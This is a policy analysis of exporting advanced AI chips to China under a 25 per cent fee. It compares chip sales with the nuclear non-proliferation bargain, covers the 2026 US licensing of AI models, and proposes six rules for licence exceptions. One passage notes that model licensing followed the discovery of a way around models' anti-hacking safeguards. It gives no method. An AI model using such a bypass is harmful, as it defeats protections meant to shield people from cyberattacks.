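Suppose a safety regime offers Alibaba 75,000 H200s on condition that inspectors can enter its data centres, while the United States offers the same chips for a 25 per cent fee, without inspections. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, the fee is $562.5 million. If Nvidia passes it on, Alibaba will accept the inspectors only if it prefers them to paying $562.5 million. The fee therefore limits how much inspection the regime can ask for, because any buyer that values its secrecy at more than the fee will pay instead.

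The Chinese government probably values secrecy more than access to the chips. In 1975 it refused on-site inspections of a single computer that a French company wanted to sell it for oil exploration. The H200 licence conditions do not limit what a buyer may train, so Beijing has not had to choose between secrecy and the H200.

Refusing Alibaba's order would also cost the Treasury up to $562.5 million, though there is no evidence that officials approved a particular sale for the money. The rate does not depend on how dangerous the chip is, since Huang was willing to pay the same rate on Blackwell chips, which a safety regime would restrict much more tightly.

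Beijing would have grounds to doubt the regime's purpose. An agreement with China can work only if Chinese officials believe that its limits protect both countries. That is harder to believe when the US government has described chips as a security threat and then taken a percentage of their sales. Beijing suspected that American controls were meant to hold China back even before the fee, so ending it would not remove the doubt, though it would remove one of the better arguments for it.

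Other suppliers could also claim the right to sell exceptions. If the Dutch government charged 25 per cent on the $9 billion of ASML sales that the MATCH Act puts at risk, it would collect $2.25 billion. South Korea could charge for high-bandwidth memory. A country outside the regime could then pay each supplier for the exceptions it needed, and no supplier would have standing to object to the others' sales. No supplier has proposed this. But when China sold reactors to Pakistan, it cited the waiver that Washington had won for India in 2008, and a supplier could cite paid chip exceptions in the same way.

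### The case for selling chips in return for inspection

Selling chips to China can be compatible with a safety regime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and Belfield's agreement would offer chips in the same way. He argues that this would be less hostile to China than a plain ban, because China could earn access by accepting checks. On this view, a total embargo would leave the United States with nothing to offer.

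The security conditions on the H200 licences already resemble such a bargain in some ways. If the Commerce Department added a location check and required buyers to report large training runs, its licence conditions would be fairly close to the membership terms Belfield describes.

Licensed chips are also easier to track than smuggled ones, because the exporter knows who bought them and can record each serial number. If legal sales replaced smuggling, a future regime would start with better records, even if China had just as many chips. Legal sales probably would not replace smuggling at present, because Chinese buyers want far more chips than either route supplies.

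Nuclear history gives this argument some support. Almost every country has joined the treaty, although many had other reasons to do so, such as the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. North Korea shows how the bargain can fail. It joined in 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors, but it did not admit inspectors until 1992 and announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Inspections were slow to develop everywhere. According to Belfield, the IAEA had existed for 13 years before its members agreed on a model for inspections.

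Selling first and asking for inspection later would therefore repeat an old mistake. A supplier has the most influence before it delivers, and with chips it recovers some each time a new generation comes out. The United States could still offer Blackwell chips, which it has not licensed for China, in return for checks that it did not demand for the H200. Beijing would have less reason to accept if it expected Washington to sell the Blackwell for a fee a year later anyway.

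### Licences for models

In 2026 the United States also began to require licences for access to AI models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the first case. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. The department was reportedly reacting to the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

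On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

The department published no criteria for these decisions and at first made no allowance for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Allied users lost access to Fable within weeks of the last approval for Chinese companies to buy American chips. The two policies had different purposes, and Washington is not known to have charged for the model exemptions. Evidently, even free exceptions can damage trust if nobody outside the government knows how to qualify for them.

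Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, because the United States, though a longtime ally, could deny it the GPS signal. If chip buyers reacted the same way, they would finance new suppliers and erode the concentration of supply that Belfield's agreement depends on. Building alternatives would take longer with chips than with satellites.

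### Rules drawn from past failures

The history of export controls suggests six rules for allowing exceptions without undermining the regime. They appear roughly in order of how much Washington would have to give up.

A supplier could require a location check on every advanced chip it sells abroad. This would address the smuggling that controls have failed to stop through countries such as Malaysia. The servers would cost under $1 million over several years, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and Nvidia's H100 already contains secure hardware that could sign the chip's replies to them. The check would be less useful for an H200 licensed to a company in Beijing, because it would show where the chip was but not what it was training. China, which summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, would resist the checks, and Nvidia would be reluctant to give Chinese customers a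 real reason for that suspicion.

Suppliers should also publish each approval, with the buyer, the number and the type of chip. CoCom's secrecy made it hard for honest members to prove their honesty, and the Commerce Department kept its H200 licences confidential until a congressional committee released them. Publication would cost almost nothing to administer. Nvidia and AMD would object that it revealed their customers to each other, and Chinese buyers might fear pressure from Beijing to buy from Huawei instead. Delaying publication by a few months would meet some of the commercial objection and still let allies see what Washington had sold.

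Exceptions need an expiry date, after which the buyer has to qualify again. India's nuclear waiver had none, so the suppliers gave up their best chance to ask for more, such as a commitment to the treaty banning nuclear tests. But expiry dates create uncertainty for buyers, as Samsung and SK Hynix found when Washington replaced their standing permission to equip factories in China with annual licences. Expiry would have more effect if it also applied to chips already delivered. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip slows to 1 per cent of its computing speed when its licence runs out. Many importing governments would refuse to buy chips that a foreign power could disable, and they could cite the Fable episode as a recent example.

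Quotas should be based on the danger the regime is trying to prevent. The American cap on H200 exports depends on how many H200s Americans have bought, not on what a Chinese company could train. A limit of 32,500 H200s per buyer would keep each buyer from reaching 10^26 operations within 90 days. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are all approved to buy more than that. At $30,000 a chip, holding Alibaba to that limit would cost Nvidia $1.275 billion in sales.

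A cap on each buyer would not be enough, however. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so the regime would also need a national limit. Even allies have objected to national limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped chip imports for most countries and gave 18 close allies better terms. Allies outside that group criticised the rule, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May.

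Neither the agency that grants exceptions nor its government should gain from them. The United States already had a rule against licence fees, but the White House got around it by collecting a customs duty. A new rule would have to cover any payment that a sale triggers, whatever its legal name. It could still allow a flat charge to cover the cost of inspections, since that would not rise with the value of the sale. Washington would give up at most $820 million on the H200 sales so far, and about $4.35 billion if Nvidia delivered every approved H200 at the assumed price. The White House would resist the change most, while Nvidia would welcome it if the licences survived without the fee.

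Finally, the supplier states could vote on exceptions. No ally had a say in the H200 licences, or in the American decision of 2020 to treat large drones more leniently under the missile regime. CoCom members did vote, but one objection could block a sale, and the United States kept France waiting 17 months for approval of a single computer. If an exception needed the votes of four of Belfield's five supplier states, any two could block it, but no state could do so alone. The arrangement would be diplomatically awkward, since none of the other four has formal relations with Taiwan, and voting would slow sales of chips that lose value every month. But the main resistance would come from Washington, because the Netherlands and South Korea could together block Nvidia's exports, much as the MATCH Act would let the United States block ASML's.
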